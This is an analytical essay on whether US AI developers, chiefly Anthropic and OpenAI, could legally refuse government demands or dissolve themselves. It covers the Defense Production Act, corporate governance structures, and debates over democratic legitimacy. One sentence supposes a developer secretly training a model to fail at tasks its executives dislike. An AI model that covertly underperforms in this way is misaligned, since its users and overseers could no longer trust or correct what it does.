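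A no-withdrawal clause binds a company only as far as a court can enforce it. Judges usually award money for a broken contract and are reluctant to supervise a complicated service for years. If the company has closed, the customer must claim the money alongside its other creditors. The clause is therefore a strong deterrent to a company that wants to drop one customer and stay in business, but a weaker one to a company willing to close.

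### How China differs

Chinese law gives the state broader powers on paper. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets officials requisition civilian property and facilities, with compensation, once the state has declared a mobilisation. It also makes men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 liable for "defence service", which includes support for the armed forces. American law has no equivalent duty for civilians, so Chinese officials would have a clearer basis for making a laboratory's engineers stay. A separate law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work even when no mobilisation has been declared.

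Shareholders of a Chinese company can still vote to dissolve it. But officials could use licences, investigations and bans on leaving the country to dissuade them, and the company could not count on a court to intervene as Lin did for Anthropic. Closing might achieve little anyway, because several leading Chinese developers have published their models' weights.

### From order to closure

Suppose Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act without new limits. A US developer sells one frontier model through its own servers and a cloud host, and the Pentagon has a copy on a classified network. The president orders the developer to supply the model, with updates, for a use its contract forbids. Its leaders decide to close the company rather than comply.

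| What happens | Settled law | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| The developer receives a rated order | Wilful disobedience of a valid order is a crime | Whether the order can override the usage restrictions |
| It sues | A judge can suspend an order within days, but suing does not suspend it automatically | Whether a judge would suspend one the president calls vital to defence |
| It shuts off the model for everyone | Customers can claim damages for broken contracts | Whether closing ends the duty to supply or breaks it |
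| The engineers resign | The government cannot force them to work without a draft | Whether enough would leave to stop the work |
| Officials turn to the cloud host | The DPA applies to cloud companies too | Whether they can make a host run a model that belongs to someone else |
| The Pentagon keeps using its copy | A copyright owner cannot get an injunction against a federal agency | How much compensation, if any, the developer would receive |
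| The founders try to delete the weights | They cannot defy a court order or destroy evidence to obstruct an investigation | Whether the DPA order alone forbids deletion |
| The company enters bankruptcy | Its creditors have a claim on the proceeds of its assets | Whether the government could buy or take the weights |

Rozenshtein, citing Bullock, writes that a company resisting an actual Defense Production Act order would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a court to block the order. That would avoid prosecution, but the Pentagon could use the model for the disputed purpose until the court acted. If the company's leaders thought even a few days of that use would do grave harm, they would have to risk prosecution or close while the case was pending.

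In this example, closing would probably deny the Pentagon future models from this developer and might interrupt civilian service, but it would have little effect on the copy on the classified network. The government might most easily get another copy from the cloud host, because the host is still in business, already stores the weights and would be protected from a lawsuit by the developer if it obeyed a DPA order.

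The leaders would have had more legal freedom a month earlier, before the order arrived. They could have closed the company without disobeying anyone, and perhaps deleted the copies they controlled, if no creditor, contract or lawsuit prevented it. But they would have given up the whole company over a demand that might never have come. Officials can therefore benefit from merely threatening an order. Baker observes that officials who have a power available can sometimes get a result "through consultation without invoking the law."

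## Who inside the company could decide to stop?

A chief executive can turn off a product but cannot dissolve a large company alone. Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are both incorporated, has different rules for withdrawing a product, selling a business and dissolving a company, though people may call all three "shutting down".

### Withdrawing, selling and dissolving

Refusing a contract or withdrawing a product is a management decision. Delaware law makes the board of directors responsible for running a company, and boards leave most decisions to executives. Shareholders don't vote on a withdrawal, even if the product brings in all the company's revenue. Amodei announced the February refusal in his own name, and in June Anthropic turned off its two models in less than five hours. A chief executive who wanted to withdraw every model would be reckless not to ask the board first, but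 the directors could approve the withdrawal in one meeting.

A sale of substantially all the company's assets needs approval from the board and from shareholders with a majority of the votes. When an ordinary company sells control, its directors must generally seek the best price. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can also consider what the buyer will do, so they could accept a lower price from a buyer that promised to keep the company's usage restrictions. After the sale, though, the buyer would decide how to answer the next demand.

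To dissolve a company, a majority of the whole board must first resolve that dissolution is advisable, and then shareholders with a majority of the votes must agree. Shareholders can skip the board only if all those entitled to vote consent in writing, which is practically impossible for a listed company. After dissolution, the company continues to exist for at least three years to settle lawsuits, pay its debts and distribute what remains.

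The directors could also end the business without a shareholder vote. They could withdraw every product, keep paying the bills until the money ran out, and then file for bankruptcy, which a board can usually do on its own authority. But the court and the creditors would then decide what happened to the company's property, instead of the directors.

### What directors owe, and to whom

Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, quotes a July 2026 ruling by Delaware's Court of Chancery, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, which held that directors of ordinary companies must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization". In practice they have more freedom than this suggests, because judges rarely second-guess a business decision made carefully and without a conflict of interest. Directors could turn down a Pentagon contract, for example, because it might drive away engineers or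 customers.

They would struggle to justify closing a profitable company for the benefit of strangers. In 2010 the same court struck down a measure that Craigslist's founders adopted to protect the site's public-service culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. The judge held that a for-profit company could not openly pursue a policy of not maximising its value.

The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance profit against the company's stated public benefit and the interests of the people it affects, but Delaware law does not specify how much weight to give each. Directors meet this duty if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest, and reach a decision that a person of sound judgement could approve.

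Anthropic's directors could therefore refuse a lucrative contract if they thought the resulting surveillance would harm Americans more than the money would help shareholders. They could also sign it if they thought a careful supplier would do less damage than a careless one. Courts would probably uphold either decision, so the balancing duty permits a costly refusal but doesn't require one.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed PBC, they need to hold 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price on 20 November, $2 million would buy about 22,500 shares in a company worth about $1.5 trillion. Many investment funds could therefore sue, but the people under surveillance could not unless they owned enough stock. A shareholder could in theory complain that the directors had been too willing to comply, but investors who sue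 are more likely to object to lost profits.

PBC status also does not permit directors to break the law. As a Delaware judge wrote in a 2011 case about a coal company, "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." A board that believes a government order is invalid can challenge it, but directors who knowingly defy a valid one may be personally liable, even if they have good reasons.

### How Anthropic divides control

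Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. Two shares that the public can't buy carry most of the control. In its October filing, Anthropic called the arrangement "a novel capital and corporate governance structure".

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds Anthropic's only Class T share. The share carries no claim on profits and no vote on general shareholder matters, but it lets the trustees elect and remove four of the seven directors. Anthropic created the trust in 2023 and gave it the right to elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees have no financial stake in the company, which Anthropic says makes them independent enough to weigh the public's interests alongside shareholders'.

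*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four current trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat is vacant. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that trustees serve one-year terms, can be renewed any number of times, and choose their own successors.

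Anthropic's seven co-founders hold the other special share, Class F, through a limited liability company. The share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters and elects the remaining three directors. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and together these make up roughly a tenth of the company. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but this would not reduce the Class F vote. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the purpose of the founders' voting power was to insulate them from outside shareholders.

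If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes divide in the same proportions as those of the ordinary Class A shares. The Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining in the company. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder.

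Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry no claim on profits and allow a vote on only a limited set of matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Amazon and Google, which own about 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the company, hold Class N shares, which normally carry no vote.

### Following two proposals through the company

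If the government made a demand that Anthropic's executives considered intolerable, Amodei could order the withdrawal of every Claude model on his own, but the directors could reverse the order or dismiss him. If all seven directors met, four votes would decide the matter.

The four directors whom the trust elects could therefore order a withdrawal over the objections of the other three, and replace a chief executive who refused to carry it out. They could also block a withdrawal that the founders wanted. The trustees themselves have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They could advise the directors or replace them, but finding replacements could take weeks. One of the trust's four appointments also needs outside approval, and since four is the smallest possible majority, the trustees can't be sure of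 filling the deciding seat on their own.

The founders' 50.1 per cent does not let them withdraw a product, because shareholders do not vote on that. They could replace the three directors they elect, but those three are a minority of the board. They could try to overrule the trust with the employees' help, but that would presumably also take time.

Dissolving the company would again take four board votes, this time out of the full membership, regardless of who attends. At least one director elected by the trust would have to agree. The company would then call a shareholder meeting and send out a formal proxy statement, which would take at least weeks and give the government and creditors time to go to court.

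If at least four of the seven founders agreed, they could pass or defeat the proposal at that meeting on their own. Otherwise, their votes would follow those of the public shareholders, who would almost certainly vote to keep a company worth $1.5 trillion. The trust and most employees would have no general vote, though the directors elected by the trust could have stopped the proposal before the meeting.

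| Who | Withdrawing every model | Dissolving the company |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Can order it unless the board objects | Can only propose it |
| Board | Can approve or block it with four of seven votes | Must approve it with four of seven votes |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Can advise or replace four directors | Can advise or replace four directors |
| Founders | Have no vote on it as shareholders | Can approve or block it if at least four agree |
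| Employees | Have no vote on it | Have no general vote |
| Public shareholders | Have no vote, but may sue | Decide the result only if the founders disagree |
| Amazon and Google | Have no vote | Normally have no vote |

Unless Anthropic's charter requires further approval, as few as six people could dissolve the company. Dario and Daniela Amodei are both founders and directors, so they would need two more directors and two more founders to agree.

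The founders would be taking a legal risk, however. In 2024 a Delaware judge considered the case of Sears Hometown, a retailer whose controlling shareholder had blocked a plan to liquidate it. The judge reasoned that controlling shareholders may generally vote as they please, but may not use their votes to change a company's course in a way they know will harm it or its other shareholders. Under that rule, the founders could safely vote to keep Anthropic running, but voting to dissolve it would invite a lawsuit. They could reply that investors had bought shares in a PBC, but no court appears to have decided whether that defense would be enough.

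They would also have a charitable reason to keep the company open. At the November closing price, 80 per cent of their ordinary shares were worth more than $100 billion. If they closed the company, the charities they had promised to support would lose most of that money.

### What Anthropic told investors

The founders opened the October filing with a letter about an earlier decision to hold back their most capable model until they had built adequate safeguards. They wrote that this meant "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors", in a passage Gadinis quotes. Investors therefore knew that the company might sacrifice profit for safety. But the example concerned a delay, which a company can recover from much more easily than closure. Mowshowitz thinks the filing as a whole plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety.

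Anthropic also warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause it "significant reputational harm" even if it won in court, and that customers might demand extra protection in their contracts. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in the filing.

These warnings make it harder for an investor to claim later that the company hid its willingness to refuse a government, but they do not release the directors from their duty to balance the shareholders' interests. If a listed company's board had secretly made a firm decision to close in response to a particular demand, investors would probably consider that important, and the company could be accused of misleading them if it said otherwise.

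### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

In November 2023 a charity controlled OpenAI's commercial business. The charity's directors owed their duty to its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human work) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI had warned investors that it might be wise to think of their money as a donation. On paper, few boards of large technology companies had been freer to put mission ahead of profit.

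On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving few details. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review later found the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety.

Executives told the directors that the company might collapse and that allowing this would violate their duties. The New York Times reported that one director, Helen Toner, replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Her reply was defensible as a statement about a charity's duties, because a charity can close a business that no longer serves its purpose. But the directors had not voted to close OpenAI, and Toner later said they had dismissed Altman to strengthen it.

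By Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Many employees admired Altman, and many expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. On Tuesday night OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

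The directors gave way without being overruled by a court, because the employees could rebuild much of the company elsewhere and Microsoft already had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology. A board that wanted to close the company could have let the staff go, but most of them might then have continued the same work at Microsoft.

The episode is weaker evidence about how employees would react to a board that refuses a government demand. OpenAI's directors acted suddenly, explained little and removed a popular leader. Employees might be far more willing to support directors who explained that they were refusing to help with mass surveillance, especially if the chief executive agreed. But a board that wants to stop and cannot persuade its staff would probably face the same problem OpenAI's directors did.

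### OpenAI's new structure

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26 per cent of the shares. As Stokel-Walker describes, it can still appoint and remove every director of the company under an agreement with California's attorney general. Anthropic's trust can elect only four of its company's seven directors.

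The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety standards. Ordinarily, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, with advice from an internal group. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule is stricter than the balancing duty at Anthropic.

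The committee's authority over safety may not cover every demand a government could make. A dangerous model is plainly a safety matter. An order to let the Pentagon use an existing model for surveillance might be one too, but OpenAI could argue that it is a matter of privacy or politics instead. The committee's power to halt releases is also better suited to a new model than to one the Pentagon already uses.

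The foundation could install directors who would withdraw every OpenAI model. Dissolving the company would be harder. The foundation owns only 26 per cent of it, so it would need the support of other shareholders, such as Microsoft or employees, unless OpenAI's charter gives the foundation extra votes on dissolution.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in charity law, told Stokel-Walker that it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this worry. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends company board meetings without a vote.

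State attorneys general also supervise the foundation because it is a charity, so public officials can enforce its obligations. This is an advantage over Anthropic's trust, though the officials could also agree to relax those obligations. If OpenAI's structure lowered its value in a share sale, a scholar interviewed by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see the company ask them to do so.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

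Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary company whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long controlled it through shares with extra votes. Demis Hassabis, who runs the laboratory, could object to a demand or resign, but he couldn't stop Google from complying.

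Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation (PBC) under Nevada law. CNBC later reported that xAI had given up that status by May 2024. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, has since absorbed xAI. A PBC can usually become an ordinary company if its board and the holders of a majority of its voting shares agree, so the status offers little protection against a controlling owner who changes his mind.

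At either company, one or two people with enough votes could probably bring about a refusal more easily than Anthropic's seven founders could. No separate body is responsible for asking them to refuse.

### People who can stop a company without a vote

Employees are probably the most powerful group outside the boardroom. They forced OpenAI to take back its chief executive. In 2018, protests by Google's employees led the company not to renew its Project Maven contract, though the Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors. If a developer's best engineers threatened to resign over a demand, its leaders would have a business reason to refuse as well as a moral one. But employees also tend to own shares and need their jobs, so they may resist closing the company even if they would support refusing a demand and losing one contract.

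Cloud providers can interrupt a developer's business faster than its board can, because they own many of the computers it runs on. They can also cause a shutdown without intending to. Amazon, a large shareholder with no ordinary vote, helped set off the events that took Fable 5 offline when it reported the bypass to the government. A cloud provider may be unwilling to help a developer resist officials, because it has government contracts to protect.

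Suppliers have financial power too. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's filing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Broadcom, a chip company, has offered to finance $42 billion of chip rent with notes at 9 per cent interest, and that Google can tie some of its funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic withdrew Claude everywhere, it might lose some of this funding just as its revenue disappeared.

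Anthropic could afford to withdraw for several months, though doing so would be expensive. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the listing, and Zinner reports that the share sales brought in about $117 billion more. After paying the $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due in the year from 30 September, Anthropic would have well over $150 billion left, before salaries, taxes and refunds to customers. It could not afford to withdraw permanently, because it has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over the longer term.

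Sharma (2026), an adviser on AI standards, recommends in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that boards plan for a possible decision to stop. He suggests that before each launch, the finance chief work out what a 90-day delay would cost. With that figure, a board can judge a demand without guessing whether refusal would bankrupt the company.

Investors have lost some of their power over Anthropic. Fortune reported that before the listing, a large enough majority of them could end the trust. If Mowshowitz is right about the new structure, the founders and employees can now overrule the trust. Public investors can sell their shares. A falling price wouldn't remove any directors, but they would notice it because it would reduce the value of employees' pay and make it harder to raise money.

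### Are these structures decorative?

Critics have good reasons to doubt that these bodies would stop anything. OpenAI's directors used their strongest power in 2023 and lost their seats within days. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety research, which supports his view.

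Anthropic's executives need the trust's consent in one published case. Sharma explains that both the board and the trust must approve the company's risk report if it wants to proceed with a model mainly because other developers' models already create similar risks. For most other decisions about risk, the chief executive and another company officer have the final say.

The structures look more useful if the executives already want to refuse, and the critics are mostly wrong about that case. Amodei turned down the Pentagon in February without worrying that an activist investor would replace the board, and the Class F share now makes such a campaign almost hopeless. PBC status also gives the directors a legal defence if shareholders sue. The critics are mostly right about executives who want to comply. The trust could be a useful check on founders who became less willing to make sacrifices,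 but it has not publicly forced them to give up a profitable decision.

### Are they unaccountable?

Other critics worry that these bodies have too much power. In Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, Theo Francis called the trust opaque and said Anthropic had not disclosed its rules. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) also urged the company to publish the trust agreement. Anthropic filed it later that month, which answered much of the complaint about secrecy.

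The agreement gives outside shareholders little power to enforce it. Sharma notes that to sue, they must hold at least 10 per cent of the relevant votes for a year and keep that stake throughout the case. Hardly any investor could do that in a company of Anthropic's size. The trustees choose their successors, and nobody represents the customers or the wider public. If the trustees and founders agreed to close the company, millions of people would lose a service they relied on without having any say.

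The founders could answer that ordinary companies don't consult the public about closing either, and that investors knew the terms before they bought shares. This is a good answer to the investors but less convincing to everyone else, because Anthropic claims to act for the benefit of humanity, which has no way to dismiss the trustees.

Giving shareholders more votes would not solve the problem, since they are likely to care more about profit than about surveillance or public safety. OpenAI's arrangement is better in this respect because elected attorneys general can enforce some of its promises. Anthropic could accept similar supervision without giving investors control over its safety decisions. Its listing has already made it somewhat more open. A public company must generally announce a director's departure within four business days, so if the trustees removed directors over a government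 demand, the public would at least find out quickly that they had gone.

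## Should a private company be able to refuse an elected government?

No one who could make Anthropic refuse a demand, or shut the company down, holds public office. Many critics of the February refusal saw this as the main problem. They thought elected leaders should decide how to defend the country, and that a supplier should not overrule them.

### The case against refusal

The critics' argument has four steps:

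1. Elected governments answer to voters, and company executives do not.
2. Decisions about defence and security therefore belong to the government.
3. A company that withholds an important technology puts its own judgement in place of the government's.
4. The more powerful the technology, the less a country can tolerate this.

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, concentrated on accountability. In a post quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, he asked, "Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives?" Voters can remove a president but not Dario Amodei. Sam Altman of OpenAI took a similar view, saying that "we have to trust in the democratic process" and that it would be bad for society if companies stopped working for the government because they disliked who was in charge, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government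 Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?*

Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, argued that Congress writes the laws, the president signs them and agencies comply. He objected to a company adding policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). Even some critics of the Pentagon accept this principle. Wildeford points out in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* that Raytheon does not choose the targets for its missiles. If every contractor had a moral veto, the armed forces would face a patchwork of private restrictions.

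Michael also worried about dependence. Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified work until early 2026, and Fortune (2026) quotes him describing his alarm at realising that a refusal during a conflict could leave troops at risk with no alternative. Luckey added that even simple exceptions need interpreting. A company might allow autonomous weapons for defence only, but someone would have to decide whether protecting a ship during an attack counts as defence. A supplier with a contractual say in that decision is helping to make military policy.

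Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, based his argument on the power of the technology. In January, Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson took the comparison literally and wrote that if a private company invented nuclear weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have every reason to destroy it. He concluded that the government will either destroy Anthropic or remove Amodei unless the company accepts "a subservient position." He did not want Anthropic destroyed and agreed that today's models do not rival the armed forces, but he thought Amodei's own predictions suggested that future models could.

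Thompson called Luckey's argument a good one but said his own did not depend on democracy. He thinks no state will tolerate an independent centre of power. A dictator could make the same argument, so of the two, only Luckey's gives elected governments a special claim to obedience.

### Declining to sell is different from governing

In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, Rozenshtein (2026) accepts that the military should control how it uses its tools. But he argues that companies can choose their customers and terms if they accept that they may lose the government's business. "Neither side gets to conscript the other," he writes. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

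Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has long called for government oversight of AI, thinks Luckey uses "democracy" to mean two different things. He argues that someone can believe elected leaders should make public policy without believing that people must work on whatever those leaders want. Wiblin associates that kind of compulsion with China and North Korea. But he concedes that the Pentagon could reasonably prefer a supplier with fewer objections.

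This reply works best for a company that declines to sell at all. Anthropic wanted to keep selling while restricting two uses, which is closer to selling the air force a fighter jet and then telling it which missions to fly. Still, the Pentagon had accepted those restrictions in its earlier contract and could buy from someone else if it no longer liked them.

Anthropic also had much less control over the military than the word "veto" suggests. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) cites several news reports that US forces used Claude to help identify targets during the strikes on Iran in March, after Trump had ordered agencies to stop using it.

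A company comes closer to governing if it hides its restrictions. According to Lawfare, the government told the district court that it feared undisclosed guardrails built around Anthropic's "private view of morality". Anthropic's two contractual exceptions were at least disclosed, and officials who know about a restriction can bargain over it or choose another supplier. They could do neither if a developer secretly trained a model to fail at tasks its executives disliked.

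Wiblin also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which nearly twice as many Americans supported AI companies restricting military use as said the military should use AI however it wants. This weakens the claim that Anthropic was defying the public. But a poll gives a company no authority to act for voters, and a different result next year would not oblige the company to change its terms.

Wiblin accuses Thompson of predicting that powerful governments will crush resistance and concluding from this that companies should submit. He adds that officials who really feared a private nuclear power would regulate the whole industry and ask Congress for new laws. Instead, they punished one company over a contract and offered deals to its competitors.

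The first criticism is strong, because showing that resistance is dangerous does not show that it is wrong. The second is good evidence about what motivated officials in this dispute, but it doesn't answer Thompson's underlying worry. If a developer did build something that rivalled the armed forces, voters would have good reason to want it under public control, even if the officials then in power had bad motives.

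### A demand can be lawful without being legitimate

A demand is lawful if the law permits it. It is legitimate if people also have good reason to accept it, for example because their representatives considered the practice and allowed it, and the people it harms can challenge it. In a democracy, most lawful demands are probably also legitimate, but new technology can create cases where a demand is lawful without being legitimate.

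Surveillance is the clearest example. Congress wrote much of the relevant law when no agency had enough staff to examine the lives of millions of people at once. AI removes that limit without any change in the law, so "lawful" now "covers a lot more territory than it used to", as Rozenshtein puts it. Thompson agrees that many apparent safeguards were just the effort surveillance required. The ACLU and CDT, two civil liberties groups, also argued in their brief supporting Anthropic (2026) that existing law does not adequately protect Americans.

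*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) describes how lawful steps could add up to repression. An AI system combines data that agencies have lawfully collected or bought, including camera footage and mortgage applications. It finds possible crimes, obtains warrants for more information and recommends prosecutions. The system would probably catch many real criminals, but officials could also use it to search for offences by their opponents while ignoring those of their allies. Defendants find it very hard to prove that a prosecution is selective.

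Officials can sometimes change what counts as lawful on their own. Rozenshtein and Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, note that OpenAI's Pentagon contract, as first published, restricted autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. Hegseth can rewrite department policy without asking Congress.

This distinction can also become an excuse, because any company can describe a law it dislikes as out of date. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, supports Anthropic's lawsuit but finds the company's ban on "mass surveillance" unclear. The term could cover cameras that compare Pentagon visitors with pictures of known terrorists, for example, or systems that track disease. He suggests banning the covert, warrantless collection of bulk data on Americans for intelligence purposes, but allowing Claude to analyse data the government already has. That would be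 clearer, but it wouldn't address Amodei's worry about AI combining purchased records.

Amodei also argues that developers understand the technology before legislators do. "We are the ones who see this technology on the front line," he told CBS News, as quoted by Pirate Wires. This argument is persuasive in support of his claim that Claude is too unreliable to select targets alone, because Anthropic knows more than most about how its models fail. It is less persuasive on surveillance. Anthropic's engineers can explain what a model could learn from location records, but they have no special expertise in how much privacy Americans should give up for security.

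### Refusal as a check on power

The argument for deference assumes that officials stay within the law. Rozenshtein and Wittes compare the administration's treatment of Anthropic with its attacks on Harvard, National Public Radio and several law firms. They argue that in each case officials punished a private organisation for asserting its rights and meant to intimidate others. They expected Anthropic to win in court, but the rulings have been split. Judge Lin agreed that officials had retaliated.

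O'Keefe gives a more general reason to value refusal. A president depends on soldiers and civil servants, who have consciences and a duty to obey the law, and can be prosecuted for breaking it. Their reluctance makes abuses harder to carry out. An obedient AI system might do the work of a whole department without that reluctance. O'Keefe uses this to argue for more oversight by Congress, but it may also support a supplier's right to refuse, which could replace part of the lost resistance.

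A company is a poor substitute for thousands of civil servants, though. Civil servants disagree and make separate decisions, whereas a few executives can decide for a whole company, and they can decide to comply. Abiri argues that whether to use AI to choose bombing targets should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". He also notes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude requires it to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, but does not cover some specialised models, including those for the military. The military version might therefore lack a safeguard that the public version has.

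Refusal is useful as one check among several. It can delay an abuse and bring it to public attention, but it cannot replace courts and elections.

### Would Congress do better?

Writers on both sides of the dispute want Congress to set the rules for military AI. Rozenshtein argues that only legislation can bind the government regardless of which company supplies the model or who is president. In *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) expect the Pentagon to seek military advantage and Anthropic to seek customers' trust, and they warn against assuming that either is acting in the public interest. They want new limits on military uses of AI and stronger legal protection for suppliers.

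In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Gantt (2026) agrees with both of Anthropic's exceptions but thinks the company was wrong to set them. A later chief executive could quietly drop them. Gantt also worries that private restrictions make legislation less likely. If the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's terms, voters might never have learned about the issue, and legislators would have felt less pressure to act.

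But the refusal did make the issue public, as Gantt acknowledges. Whitesides (2026), a member of the House of Representatives, wrote to Hegseth on the day of the deadline that the reported ultimatum risked sidestepping Congress's oversight. In June, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision on human control of lethal force to the annual defence bill. The dispute may not have caused either step, but both make it hard to argue that Anthropic's refusal stopped legislators from acting.

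O'Keefe thinks Congress cannot anticipate every important choice in designing a government AI system. He proposes that Congress ban AI by default in a few sensitive areas, such as domestic intelligence and prosecutions, and then vote on each system the president wants to use there. Congress would see the test results and could limit who operates each system. O'Keefe admits that a gridlocked Congress might handle this badly, but thinks leaving the decisions to the executive would be worse.

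None of these proposals covers what a company should do before Congress acts. Michael treats the absence of a ban as permission, while Amodei treats it as evidence that the law has fallen behind. Either could be right about a particular use. But Congress can leave a practice legal without requiring anyone to help with it, so the absence of a ban is a weak argument for forcing a company to sell.

### Four demands

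Suppose a court orders a developer to help with an investigation and an appeals court upholds the order. Legislators wrote the law and independent judges heard the company's objections, so the company could not plausibly claim to be defending democratic procedure by refusing. It should normally comply and campaign to change the law. If its leaders think the order is a grave wrong, they can still refuse as civil disobedience, but they should do so openly and accept the punishment.

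The D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic but did not order it to accept the "any lawful use" clause, so Anthropic can keep rejecting the clause without defying the court.

A company has a much better case for refusing when the threat against it has no basis in statute. The government's own lawyers conceded, for example, that no law authorised Hegseth's boycott. If Congress writes the laws and agencies comply, as Michael said, an official who invents a penalty is the one departing from democratic control. But companies are biased judges of their own disputes, and the law is often uncertain when a threat is made, so the company should seek a court ruling as soon as it can. However, the company has no right to the government's future business, and an official who only threatens to buy elsewhere is not abusing power in the same way.

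The hardest demands to judge are those that are lawful but could do serious harm. Suppose the government asks a developer to build O'Keefe's system for finding crimes, and no law forbids it. Officials can say that voters elected them to fight crime and that courts will supervise the prosecutions. The developer can answer that Congress never considered a system like this and that the damage may be hard to undo. It seems reasonable for the developer to decline the work, explain why and leave the government free to find another developer. It would be much less reasonable to accept the contract and then disable the system when officials used it in a way the contract allowed.

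Altman generally favours deference to the government, and said he was terrified of AI companies acting as if they had more power than it does. But he also pledged that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution", as quoted by Semafor. If the courts disagreed, keeping that pledge would mean putting his judgement in place of theirs. Altman and Amodei therefore disagree more about when a company should refuse than about whether it ever may.

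If Congress debated O'Keefe's system and specifically approved it, the developer could no longer say that the law had failed to keep up. It could still decline as a matter of conscience, unless the law required it to take part, but it should admit that it is disagreeing with a democratic decision.

Finally, an authoritarian government might demand a model that identifies dissidents. Luckey's argument gives the company no reason to comply, because the people under surveillance cannot vote the government out. Thompson's reasoning still suggests that the government would punish a refusal, and executives with employees in the country, as Telenor had in Myanmar, should take that risk seriously. But the risk of punishment does not mean the government deserves obedience.

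An elected government can still persecute a minority or act outside its own territory. Britain's reported demand for access to the data of Apple users worldwide would have affected millions of people who could not vote in British elections.

### Closing instead of refusing

Closing is easier to defend than selective refusal in one respect, because the company gives up its own power over the model as well as denying that power to the government. It no longer bargains over which missions its model may support, so Luckey's worry about executives interpreting military terms no longer applies. Thompson could hardly call a company with no product an independent centre of power, although whoever acquired its weights might become one.

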